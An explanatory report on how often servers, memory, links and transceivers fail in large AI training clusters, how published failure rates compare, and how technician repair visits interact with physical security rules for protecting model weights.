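# Hardware Failures and Technician Access in Large AI Training Clusters

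## What breaks in a training cluster, and why physical access matters

A training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to produce one AI model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The largest models have trillions of weights. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for this work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train the largest of its Llama 3 models. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) put later runs at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*.

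With that many parts in one machine, something is nearly always broken, and a technician eventually has to go and fix it. The racks also hold the model's weights, so repairs are a security problem as well as a maintenance one. RAND, a US research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. Security staff therefore want very few people near the racks, but operations staff need people there often. This conflict gets worse the more often someone has to open a rack.

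### From the chip to the fibre

Each accelerator has its own working memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks of chips beside the processor. In most of the clusters that operators have described, eight accelerators share one server with ordinary processors, main memory, solid-state drives, power supplies and network cards. A fast private connection (NVLink or NVSwitch on Nvidia machines) joins the accelerators inside the server, and a general-purpose connection called PCIe links each one to the rest of the machine. When one part fails, operators usually take the whole server out of service.

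ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's summary, describes an earlier Meta cluster of 24,000 GPUs in which each rack held two servers, with 16 GPUs in total. A block of 192 racks held about 3,000 GPUs, and eight blocks filled a building. Salpekar and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe a network in which one switch connects the GPUs in a rack, a second layer of switches connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. Past 100,000 GPUs, the cluster no longer fits in one building, so further links connect the buildings.

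*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design, from OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers, that splits each network card's capacity into eight slower ports, each connected to a separate parallel network. Two layers of switches can then serve 131,072 GPUs, with two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches that a three-layer design would need. This makes maintenance easier because there are fewer parts that can fail.

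Optical parts fail often. Copper cables only work over short distances, so longer links use glass fibre with an optical transceiver at each end, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. Many newer layouts use fibre even between the server and its first switch. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that transceivers fail more often than copper cables.

Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024) lists three of the most common faults. A GPU can "fall off", meaning that its server no longer detects it. Memory can develop errors that the hardware cannot correct. A network cable can fail, making the server unreachable. GPUs falling off and cable failures happen mostly while a server is new, so operators should expect more of them when a cluster first opens.

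The main causes of interruptions change from one generation to the next. By the time of the run that Salpekar and colleagues describe, on about 32,000 GPUs, HBM faults had become the top cause. Faulty GPU computation, previously first, had dropped to fourth after a good deal of engineering work. A firmware bug had also begun to lock solid-state drives into a read-only state. A planner who uses last year's list of faults to decide which spare parts to stock will probably get some of them wrong.

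Some faults don't stop anything outright. In a gray failure, a part keeps working, but slowly, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how a single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others. Silent data corruption, where a chip produces wrong answers without an error message, is harder to track down. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days.

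### Why one fault stops the job

Large models normally train in lock-step. In each step, every accelerator processes its share of the data, computes how the weights should change, and exchanges the result with the others. The accelerators update the weights and begin the next step only after the exchange is complete. At Meta, a step takes about 20 seconds. If one accelerator drops out, the exchange can't finish and the others sit idle.

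The way engineers divide the work makes this worse. Some groups of accelerators work on different data (data parallelism), some split the arithmetic of a single model layer (tensor parallelism), and some take different layers (pipeline parallelism). Because engineers combine these methods, a fault in one server can disturb the entire run, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes.

*MCCL* (2026) estimates that if each link between a network card and its switch lasts five years on average (about 43,800 hours), a cluster with 100,000 such links should see its first failure after 43,800 / 100,000 hours, or roughly 26 minutes. The estimate assumes one link per GPU, independent failures, and a job that cannot survive the loss of a link. The last assumption no longer holds everywhere. In the eight-port design, when one port on a network card fails, the server loses about 12% of that card's bandwidth and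 keeps running.

To avoid starting over after a fault, the job periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume, on separate storage. Engineers or their software then replace the bad server, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. *LLM360 K2* (2025) gives a small example. Its developers trained on 60 servers with 480 GPUs and kept four more servers in reserve. When hardware failed, which happened almost every week, they swapped in a reserve server and relaunched the whole job. Because of these reserve machines, called a spare pool, nobody has to rush to repair a broken server.

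Restarts get slower as clusters grow. Software must find a replacement, reopen the connections between all the GPUs, reload the checkpoint and run a slow first training step. In tests by Salpekar and colleagues, reopening the connections alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With 100,000 GPUs, they estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a full recovery time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would leave 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%.

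To fix this, they divided the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete model, and restarted only the replica with the fault. They report that this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%. Araujo and colleagues do something similar for the network, where traffic moves off a dead link within microseconds and the repair goes into the queue at low priority.

Neither method repairs anything. Here, an interruption is any event that stops a training job, and a visit is any occasion when a person physically works on a rack, server, cable or switch. A crashed operating system can interrupt the job but need only a remote reboot, while a failed transceiver may interrupt nothing and still need a technician later. Software that makes interruptions less disruptive also makes visits less urgent, but it does not by itself eliminate them.

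### Where the weights are during training

During training, the weights are mostly in the accelerators' high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than in guarded storage, because the chips need them at every step. A very large model does not fit on one accelerator, so tensor and pipeline parallelism split it across many, and each holds only a part.

By a rough estimate, an average server in a 100,000-GPU Meta cluster would hold only around a tenth of one percent of a model's weights. Each of Meta's replicas at that scale contains 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs, or about 600 to 1,250 servers. A model of two trillion weights, the size of the one in Meta's 32,000-GPU run, takes up 4 terabytes at an assumed two bytes per weight, so an average server would hold 3 to 6.5 gigabytes. But the cluster contains 10 to 20 complete copies, and Meta keeps each replica within one zone or building to shorten the network paths.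 At two servers to a rack, a full copy occupies roughly 300 to 600 racks in the same place.

Each part of the model can also be traced to a particular server. In one case of silent corruption, Salpekar and colleagues saw 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, jump to absurd values. They found the machine responsible by using the map that assigns parts of the model to servers. Someone with that map could tell which rack holds which part of the model.

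The weights are also copied outside HBM. When a replica recovers, healthy GPUs write their state into the main memory of their own servers, and the recovering GPUs fetch it from there. The job also writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds per step, so the storage system holds complete copies too. The only racks that store no weights are those with only switches, which still carry the job's traffic, and those with spare servers that have not yet joined a job. A technician who opens a random rack in a busy cluster will almost certainly open one that holds part of the model.

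### Security levels, and rules for people at the rack

The RAND report cited earlier sets the usual standard for protecting weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including seven classed as unauthorised physical access, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

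| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate-effort, opportunistic attempts | Guards; entry for authorised people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices |
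| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | No person or pair can enter without further approval; no phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Armed guards; nobody works on the system alone; frequent, rigorous inspection of devices |

RAND offers the levels as a guide for calibration, not a standard, and its experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states. Measures that greatly reduce productivity were the most controversial, and a rule that doubles the number of people at each repair is surely one of them.

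The upper security levels' requirements for a training cluster depend on where the protected area ends. RAND allows that area to be a single device or an entire data centre, and at SL5 it expects training to take place on a completely isolated network. In that case, the ban on working alone applies to every server in the job. RAND also puts security well ahead of uptime at SL5 by barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical fault.

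Since 2024, other groups have started to turn SL5 into something people could build. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a working group of AI developers, data centre operators, chip makers and officials, and says that current best practice does not reach SL5. That group produced *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that would confine training to isolated "Weight Enclaves" and require two authorised people to be present at all times. The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo is arguing for government funding there and is also an author of the RAND report, so this is not quite independent confirmation.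 Still, nobody in this small field seems to claim that SL5 exists today.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with protected equipment, and a second authorised and competent person must be present and watching. For example, when one technician swaps a memory module, a colleague who knows that type of server stands at the open chassis until it is closed. An escort is a vetted person who accompanies and watches anyone not cleared to be in the area alone, such as a manufacturer's engineer inspecting a faulty switch.

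Device control means any limit on the tools, laptops, storage media, phones and spare parts that enter or leave the hall or connect to protected equipment. A technician might have to leave a phone in a locker by the door and use a diagnostic laptop that never leaves the hall. These limits matter because, according to RAND, a USB cable on sale for $180 can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

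### The question in numbers

Rules like these are easy to follow in a vault that people enter twice a week, but a big training site may need several rack visits an hour, day and night. Four an hour, for example, would be 96 a day and about 35,000 a year. Each would need a second person watching, possibly an escort, and a check of tools and parts on the way in and out. Rules designed for rare entry might not work at that pace. The queue of broken servers might grow, or the rules might lapse unnoticed, for instance if the second person starts looking at a phone that should have been in the locker.

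The reference cluster here is illustrative and does not represent a particular site. It has 400,000 GPUs in 50,000 servers of eight. That is only about four times the size of the cluster that Salpekar and colleagues tested, and Araujo and colleagues already write of networks with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Eight GPUs per server matches the published accounts from Meta and K2, but planners with denser machines can change this number. Even if each server needed a technician only once in 1,000 days, the cluster would need 50 visits a day, or about two every hour.

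## Collecting published failure rates and putting them in one unit

Operators report failures in whatever form suits the document they are writing. Some give a count for a whole training run. Others give a percentage of servers per month, an average time between failures, or only a breakdown of causes. Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day is a good common unit because it doesn't depend on the size of the cluster or the length of the run, and Salpekar and colleagues already use it for Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs. The calculation is:

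interruptions ÷ (servers ÷ 1,000) ÷ days

Most published figures need converting to failures per 1,000 servers per day. If a source counts GPUs, dividing by eight gives the number of servers. If it gives the average number of hours between failures across a whole cluster, dividing 24 by that number gives the cluster's failures per day. Multiplying a monthly percentage of servers by ten and dividing by 30 converts it to this unit, so 3% a month becomes 1 failure per 1,000 servers per day. Multiplying a rate in this unit by 50 gives the daily failures for the 50,000-server reference cluster.

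### Meta's Llama 3 run

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for things like firmware upgrades and dataset changes, and the other 419 were unexpected. Since 16,384 GPUs fill 2,048 servers, the rate is 419 ÷ 2.048 ÷ 54, or about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. That cluster had an unexpected interruption roughly every three hours. Including the planned interruptions raises the rate to 4.2. The largest companies have since moved to newer hardware, but later estimates still rely on this figure.

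Meta's table of causes contains a mistake. It lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. A share of 30.1% would fit 126 interruptions. The counts in the table add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only 94.9%, and this row accounts for the whole gap. Meta's statement that GPU issues made up 58.7% of the total has the same problem, because the counts in the GPU rows add up to 268, or 64%. The overall rate is the same whichever number is wrong. The counts are probably the safer choice, since they add up to the total.

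The hardware share is also slightly uncertain. Meta puts it at about 78%, which gives a hardware rate of 3.0. Adding up every row except software bugs, dependencies and unexplained timeouts gives 85%, or a rate of 3.2. Either rate is accurate enough for planning.

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts the same 419 interruptions into a lifetime per GPU. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days gives about 880,000 GPU-days, or one failure for every 2,100 GPU-days (about 50,000 GPU-hours). At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes, and a cluster of a million would have one every 3 minutes.

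The arithmetic is correct, but Epoch AI presents the 50,000 hours (about six years) as the time a single H100, the Nvidia GPU that Meta used, runs before it fails. The 419 interruptions behind that figure also include software bugs, bad cables and servers withdrawn for maintenance. Counting only the 268 in the GPU rows gives one interruption per 79,000 GPU-hours, or about nine years. A planner who took six years as the life of a GPU and then added cable and software faults would count those faults twice.

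Mixing up GPUs and servers causes a bigger error. Llama 3's rate of 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers is about 0.5 per 1,000 GPUs, and many sources write "nodes", "machines" or "hosts" without saying how many GPUs are in each. A planner who applied the per-server rate to the reference cluster's 400,000 GPUs would expect about 1,500 interruptions a day instead of 190.

### Meta's 32,000-GPU run

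Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate for Meta's later job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day on about 4,000 servers. Their table of causes lists 678 interruptions. They don't give the collection period, but at nine a day it would be about ten weeks.

Splitting the 2.3 in proportion to those counts makes the two runs comparable by cause. The split assumes that each server has eight GPUs and that the 2.3 covers the same interruptions as the table. In the table below, a dash means Meta did not list the cause for that run.

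| Cause | Llama 3 run: count | Per 1,000 servers per day | 32,000-GPU run: count | Per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU computation | 148 | 1.34 | 50 | 0.17 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 72 | 0.65 | 155 | 0.53 |
| PCIe device | – | – | 122 | 0.41 |
| Software bug | 54 | 0.49 | 48 | 0.16 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 0.32 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 0.29 | 42 | 0.14 |
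| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 0.17 | 8 | 0.03 |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 0.06 | 61 | 0.21 |
| Silent data corruption or invalid numbers | 6 | 0.05 | 37 | 0.13 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.10 |
| Operating system fault | – | – | 39 | 0.13 |
| System reboot | – | – | 38 | 0.13 |
| Everything else | 26 | 0.24 | 12 | 0.04 |
| Total | 419 | 3.8 | 678 | 2.3 |

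HBM interruptions fell slightly per server, from 0.65 to 0.53, even though their share of all interruptions rose from 17% to 23%. They rank first because interruptions from faulty GPU computation fell by a factor of eight.

Some of that fall may come from relabelling. The PCIe row in the later table includes GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, and Meta's engineers might have counted a few of those as faulty GPUs in 2024. Even if every PCIe interruption were counted as a faulty GPU, the combined rate would be 0.58, less than half of the earlier 1.34, so the improvement looks real.

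Other causes became more frequent. Interruptions from solid-state drives more than tripled per server, largely because of the firmware bug. Communication timeouts, which occur when the software that moves data between GPUs stops waiting for one of them, also more than tripled. The error message doesn't identify the cause, so any of the 61 timeouts could have come from a dead cable, a crashed program or a faulty GPU.

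### Every 50 minutes or every 18?

At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a job on 100,000 GPUs (12,500 servers) would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues instead give one failure every 18 minutes at that size, which is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. That is nearly three times the rate they measured on the smaller job.

They don't explain the difference. In the introduction they describe the 18 minutes as an estimate from their studies, but later they describe it as production data. If it is an estimate, it isn't a simple scaling-up of either measured rate, because 2.3 would give 50 minutes and 3.8 would give 30. If it is production data, either something about the larger cluster made each server fail more often or the engineers counted failures differently.

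The age of the hardware alone could explain a threefold difference. Meta has said that GPUs drop out and cables fail mostly while a server is new, and a company that has just assembled 100,000 GPUs probably has many new servers. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the AI lab of the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes a 20-fold drop in the daily hardware failure rate as engineers worked through early faults. But Salpekar and colleagues don't give the age of either set of servers.

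The extra network between buildings is a more obvious explanation, but a weaker one. Network faults on the 32,000-GPU job came to only 0.12 per 1,000 servers per day. That rate would have to be about 35 times higher for the network alone to raise the total from 2.3 to 6.4. Long links between buildings may well be less reliable than short ones inside a hall, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

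Some faults may also appear only at scale. The South Korean software company Lablup, in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), describes a storage bottleneck that appeared on 60 servers but never in tests on two to four. Time limits in the communication software could cause similar problems, since a delay that 32,000 GPUs tolerate might trigger a timeout when 100,000 have to respond. Or "failure" may cover more than "interruption" does, such as a server that breaks while the job is already stopped because of another failure.

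Meta's argument depends on which rate is right. Salpekar and colleagues base the case for their fault-tolerant training method on a failure every 18 minutes. If failures came every 50 minutes and recovery still took 10 minutes, about 80% of the time would already be useful under the old method, the same figure they report for the new one. This doesn't mean they chose the rate to suit their argument, but 6.4 has less support than 2.3. A planner can reasonably use 6.4 as the high end of a range.

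### Smaller clusters and other companies

*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper about recovering from faults when a model is in use, cites an IBM figure that 2 to 5% of servers have a hardware failure each month, or 0.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's rate of 2.3 is higher partly because it includes interruptions not caused by hardware. About 78% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job were due to hardware, which gives a hardware rate of 1.8, just above the top of IBM's range. The IBM figure also counts a server only once if it fails twice in a month.

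Lablup's figure comes from a cluster of 63 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Lablup and four other companies ran it in late 2025 and recorded 17 failures in 55 days, which is 4.9 failures per thousand servers per day. Five of the failures were in the NVLink connections between GPUs, two were memory errors, two were GPUs that dropped out, and five were problems such as slow running that don't neatly match an error code.

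Seventeen events is a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 8. Lablup also relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which don't cover network cards or optical cables, so the count probably misses some faults that would have stopped Meta's job. These data can't show whether B200 servers are more or less reliable than the H100 servers in the Llama 3 run.

Reported rates are much higher for older runs. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), collects several of them. Training of Meta's OPT model was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Those GPUs filled 124 servers, so the rate is at least 23 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. BLOOM, an openly released model, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, or between 3 and 6 per 1,000 servers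 per day. Li and colleagues cite another study with one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, which would be about 24 in the same unit if each server held eight GPUs.

The drop from OPT's 23 to Meta's 2.3 doesn't show that hardware has become ten times more reliable. The OPT count includes infrastructure trouble and other outside causes as well as hardware failures, while BLOOM's counts only GPUs and is close to today's figures. Better fault-handling software probably accounts for much of the difference, though none of these sources separates its effect from that of more reliable hardware.

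### New machines, and machines that keep failing

vivo AI Lab reports that the daily hardware failure rate on its cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from 2% to 0.1%, but doesn't say whether these are percentages of servers or of GPUs. If they are percentages of servers, the rate fell from 20 to 1 failures per 1,000 servers per day. If they are percentages of GPUs, both figures are eight times higher, assuming eight GPUs per server.

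The same report describes a vivo job that ran on 2,048 GPUs for 139 hours without an interruption, which helps decide between the two readings. At 1 failure per 1,000 servers per day, 256 servers would have about 1.5 failures in that time, and the chance of having none would be a bit more than one in five. At 8 per 1,000, they would have about 12 failures, and having none would be almost impossible. So 0.1% of servers is the likelier reading, if failures come at random.

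In the reference cluster of 50,000 servers, an early rate of 20 hardware failures per 1,000 servers a day would mean 1,000 failures a day, compared with 50 at a later rate of 1. The figure of 1,000 is too high for planning, because few sites would open all 50,000 servers at once and not every operator starts as badly as vivo did. But a rate from a settled cluster will be too low for the opening months. Epoch AI cites the break-in period as one reason published rates may not be representative, and it chose the Llama 3 data because it considered those GPUs to be past that stage. A large site that keeps adding buildings will always have some servers in their first months.

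Failures also cluster on particular machines. vivo AI Lab found that servers with a past failure were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and its engineers kept those servers out of large jobs. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job, though some of those exclusions were precautions and don't prove a fault. Meta's 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers came from seven servers.

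An operator can therefore lower its interruption rate considerably by excluding its worst machines, without making the others more reliable. This partly explains vivo's clean run and Meta's falling GPU numbers. Meta credits part of its improvement to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Somebody still has to repair or remove the faulty servers, but they no longer appear in the count.

### Job failures and broken parts

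A part can also break without stopping the job. In the Llama 3 run, solid-state drives caused three interruptions in 54 days on 2,048 servers, or one for every 100 years of server time. Drives don't last that long, so most drive failures probably don't stop a job. Power supplies, which also caused three interruptions, are similar because racks often have spare power capacity. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how IBM at first put three servers in each rack of its Vela cluster to keep full power redundancy. If a supply fails in a rack like that, the servers keep running, but someone still has to replace it.

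Interruption counts are therefore a fair measure of how often training stops, but they track hardware failures unevenly. Interruption and failure counts are close for GPUs, which the job uses constantly. For drives, power supplies, fans and backup network links, interruption counts can miss most failures. They can also overcount failures, as when one bad GPU crashes a job five times before anyone identifies it.

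### Links and transceivers

This gap is widest for network parts. Their published failure rates are usually per link or per transceiver, so converting them requires an assumption about how many links or transceivers each server has.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites an Alibaba figure that 0.057% of the links between network cards and their first switches fail each month. Assuming one link per GPU, 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each have 8,000 of these links, and about 4.6 would fail per month, or 0.15 per day. At that rate, an average link would last more than 140 years.

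*MCCL* assumes a much shorter link life of five years. That gives 4.4 link failures per 1,000 servers per day, about 29 times Alibaba's rate and 14 times what Meta saw from network faults in the Llama 3 run. At 100,000 GPUs, the result is 26 minutes between failures, which is close to Epoch AI's 30 minutes only by coincidence. Epoch AI scaled up a measured rate for failures of all causes, while the five years in *MCCL* is an illustration that covers only links.

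For optical transceivers, Borrill reproduces a slide from a November 2025 session of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs. The slide lists planning assumptions of 10 million hours between hard failures for each transceiver and 300,000 hours between flaps, in which a link drops out and then comes back by itself. These figures are not measurements, and Borrill, who is arguing for a new kind of link protocol, doesn't vouch for them.

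Some of the results in Borrill's version don't follow from the assumptions, so it is safer to recalculate them than to copy them. The table gives a hard failure every four days for 20,000 GPUs and every seven days for 200,000, although the larger cluster has about ten times as many transceivers. The assumptions give closer to seven hours for the larger cluster, so "days" is probably a slip. Borrill's text also says that a cluster with ten million transceivers would have a hard failure every few days, but dividing 10 million hours by ten million transceivers gives one every hour.

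The slide's smallest cluster has about five transceivers per GPU, or 40 per server. A thousand servers then have 40,000 transceivers, which together run 960,000 hours a day. That works out to about 0.1 hard failures and 3.2 flaps per 1,000 servers per day. In the reference cluster, with two million transceivers, the same rates would mean about five hard failures and 160 flaps a day.

The figures for dead links are fairly close. Alibaba's is 0.15, the slide's is 0.1, and Meta's network interruptions were 0.32 in the Llama 3 run and 0.12 in the later one. They count different things, so the agreement is partly luck, but a rate much above 0.3 for hard network failures would need a good explanation. Flaps are far more common, and their rate is far less certain. A flap may stop a job, slow it down or have no noticeable effect, depending on how quickly the network reroutes traffic.

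Links can also slow down without failing. *MCCL* cites a finding that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, and that slowdowns from faulty hardware can last much longer. The rates above probably include few of these slowdowns.

### Figures that don't convert

Some of the largest published datasets don't include enough information to calculate a failure rate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) covers every language-model training job on the company's platform over three months. Borrill reports 38,236 explicit failures, which left a clear error message, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs and slowdowns. Engineers also restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times, mostly to change the code or try new settings.

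The failures come to about 490 a day. To convert this to a rate per 1,000 servers, a planner needs to know how many servers were running those jobs. With 10,000 servers the rate would be 49 per 1,000 servers per day, and with 100,000 it would be 4.9. Both server counts are hypothetical, and without the real one, the dataset can't show whether ByteDance's machines are very unreliable or about as good as everyone else's. It also isn't clear how many of the explicit failures were programming errors, since a crash caused by a bug in a training script leaves an error message too.

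Lablup reproduces another ByteDance table, from the company's Minder monitoring system, which covers roughly 1,500 servers. Memory errors make up 38.9% of failures there, all hardware faults inside the server 55.8%, and software 28%. Without a total count or a period, these shares can't be converted into failure rates. A planner can use them to divide up a rate from another source, but the mix varies a lot between companies, and memory errors were only 11.8% of failures in Lablup's own cluster.

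Similarly, availability figures don't show how many failures occurred. Borrill discusses an availability of 99.98% for Google's TPUv4 systems, which means about 105 minutes of downtime a year for each pod (a large group of connected TPUs). An earlier version of the paper mistakenly gave 18 minutes. Those 105 minutes could be one long outage or 105 one-minute outages. Google also uses optical switches that route around faulty parts, so many broken TPUs might never count as downtime.

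All the rates that can be converted come from eight-GPU servers, or from clusters where eight GPUs per server is a fair assumption. Newer systems connect 72 GPUs in a single rack, and operators don't yet seem to have published comparable rates for them. As a rough estimate, one of these racks has as many GPUs as nine ordinary servers, so 1,000 servers correspond to about 111 racks. At Llama 3's rate, each rack would have an interruption about once a month. But the GPUs in these racks share far more connections than those in an eight-GPU server, and a fault in one shared part could take out all 72 at once.

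### Why these numbers are public

Epoch AI notes that manufacturers rarely disclose failure data. Most published figures come from operators, who have their own reasons for publishing. Meta chose the 54-day window it reported for Llama 3 from a longer effort. vivo AI Lab presents its clean run as evidence of good engineering, and companies with bad runs have no reason to describe them. These figures probably make ordinary operations look more reliable than they are.

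Researchers who introduce a recovery method have the opposite incentive, because frequent failures make the method look more useful. Meta's 18-minute figure comes from such a paper. Lablup has the same incentive, since it sells cluster software and devotes much of its report to how well automatic restarts work. Epoch AI used the higher of Meta's two measured rates, even though it was arguing that failures won't hold back larger training runs.

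For a settled cluster, 2.3 to 6.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day is a sensible planning range, with 3.8 in the middle. The 2.3 figure is the best supported, since it is recent and comes from a large job with a full table of causes. An operator should replace these figures with its own rate after a few months of data, and calculate early and later months separately.

The table below gives each rate in the common unit and scales it to the reference cluster. The rows for links and transceivers count broken or flapping parts, which may not interrupt anything.

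| Source | What it counts | Basis | Per 1,000 servers per day | Reference cluster, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Unexpected interruptions | 2,048 servers, 54 days | 3.8 | 190 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | Unexpected interruptions | About 4,000 servers | 2.3 | 115 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | Failures, one every 18 minutes | Estimate or production data | 6.4 | 320 |
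| IBM, cited by Li and colleagues | Servers with a hardware failure | 2–5% a month | 0.7–1.7 | 33–83 |
| Lablup | Failures, mostly without network faults | 63 servers, 55 days | 4.9 | 245 |
| vivo AI Lab, early | Hardware failures, if per server | 2% a day | 20 | 1,000 |
| vivo AI Lab, later | Hardware failures, if per server | 0.1% a day | 1 | 50 |
| OPT, in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* | Interruptions from all causes | 124 servers, two weeks | 23 or more | 1,150 or more |
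| BLOOM, in the same survey | GPU failures | 48 servers, weekly average | 3–6 | 150–300 |
| Alibaba, cited by Borrill | Failed links to the first switch | 0.057% of links a month | 0.15 | 8 |
| Industry slide, reproduced by Borrill | Dead transceivers | Assumed 10 million hours each | 0.1 | 5 |
| Industry slide, reproduced by Borrill | Transceiver flaps | Assumed 300,000 hours each | 3.2 | 160 |
| *MCCL* | Failed links to the first switch | Assumed five years each | 4.4 | 220 |

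## Deciding which failures need a person at the rack

The interruption rate measures how often training stops, but a planner also needs to know how often a technician has to visit a rack. Some interruptions end with a remote restart, while others require two or three visits to the same server. Estimating visits from interruptions takes two more numbers: the hands-on share, which is the fraction of interruptions that lead to at least one visit, and the number of visits per repair. No operator seems to publish either number directly, so a planner has to estimate them from accounts of how repairs work.

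### One server's trip through repair

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI servers. Software also called HardwareDx works out which part is broken and what a technician should do about it. By the time of the paper, Google had run the software for six months on more than 50 clusters.

Suppose an H100 server in one of those clusters starts logging errors. Monitoring software, which continuously checks sensor readings and error messages, detects the problem and takes the server offline. A testing suite then runs workloads and stress tests for many hours. If the server passes, it returns to service without anyone having touched it.

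If a machine fails its tests, the software has to find the faulty part. Each machine has more than 100 field-replaceable units, which are parts a technician can swap on site, such as GPU boards, memory modules, fans and cables. HardwareDx uses the test results, a map of how the parts connect and a record of earlier repair attempts to estimate the chance that each part is faulty. It treats any part above 50% as broken. One of its 19 component types is "software", so sometimes the diagnosis is that no part needs changing.

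Each type of part has its own repair plan. For a suspected processor fault, the technician first reseats the processor by taking it out and plugging it back in. If the server still fails its tests, the technician fits a new processor, and if that doesn't help, a new motherboard. The server goes through the testing suite again after every attempt. After too many rounds of repair, expert technicians take over and diagnose the machine by hand.

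A motherboard fault that looks like a processor fault can therefore take three visits. The visits are unlikely to be close together, because the tests take hours and, according to Wen and colleagues, the wait for a technician is even longer. Security staff would have to cover all three openings of the server, although a training log would show only one interruption.

### Why the first attempt often fails

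Reseating first is sensible because it uses no spare part and often works. But different faults can produce the same symptoms. When a server loses contact with several of its GPUs, the GPUs may be fine. If two missing GPUs share a chain of PCIe connections, the fault is probably in that chain, but if they are on separate chains, it is more likely in the GPUs or the board that holds them.

When several GPUs were missing, HardwareDx recommended PCIe repairs in 76.3% of cases and GPU repairs in only 8.5%, so a technician who swapped the GPUs first would usually have had to come back. It attributed 6.8% of cases to the board and the remaining 8.5% to software. These figures exclude about a tenth of cases, which had other symptoms as well.

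Two faults at once also cause repeat visits. Wen and colleagues found servers in which faulty memory modules caused both memory errors and slow PCIe connections. Google's older diagnostic rules called for both repairs, so technicians either replaced working parts or worked on the PCIe connection first and had to return for the memory. This pattern appeared in only 2.9% of slow-PCIe cases on Google's AI servers, but there are probably many similar combinations.

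Tests can also miss a fault. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of the machines with silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. A faulty server that passes goes back into service, causes problems again and needs another repair.

### How many visits does a repair take?

Wen and colleagues don't give the average number of rounds per repair. The closest they come is in an appendix, where they replay 941 past repairs with an experimental version of HardwareDx. At each failed test, they checked whether the software's recommendations so far included the actions that finally fixed the machine. The recommendations included those actions in 63% of the repairs, and in those cases the software would have reached them an average of 0.50 rounds sooner than the real repair did. Google's existing system recommended the right actions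 in 56% of repairs and would have reached them 0.29 rounds sooner.

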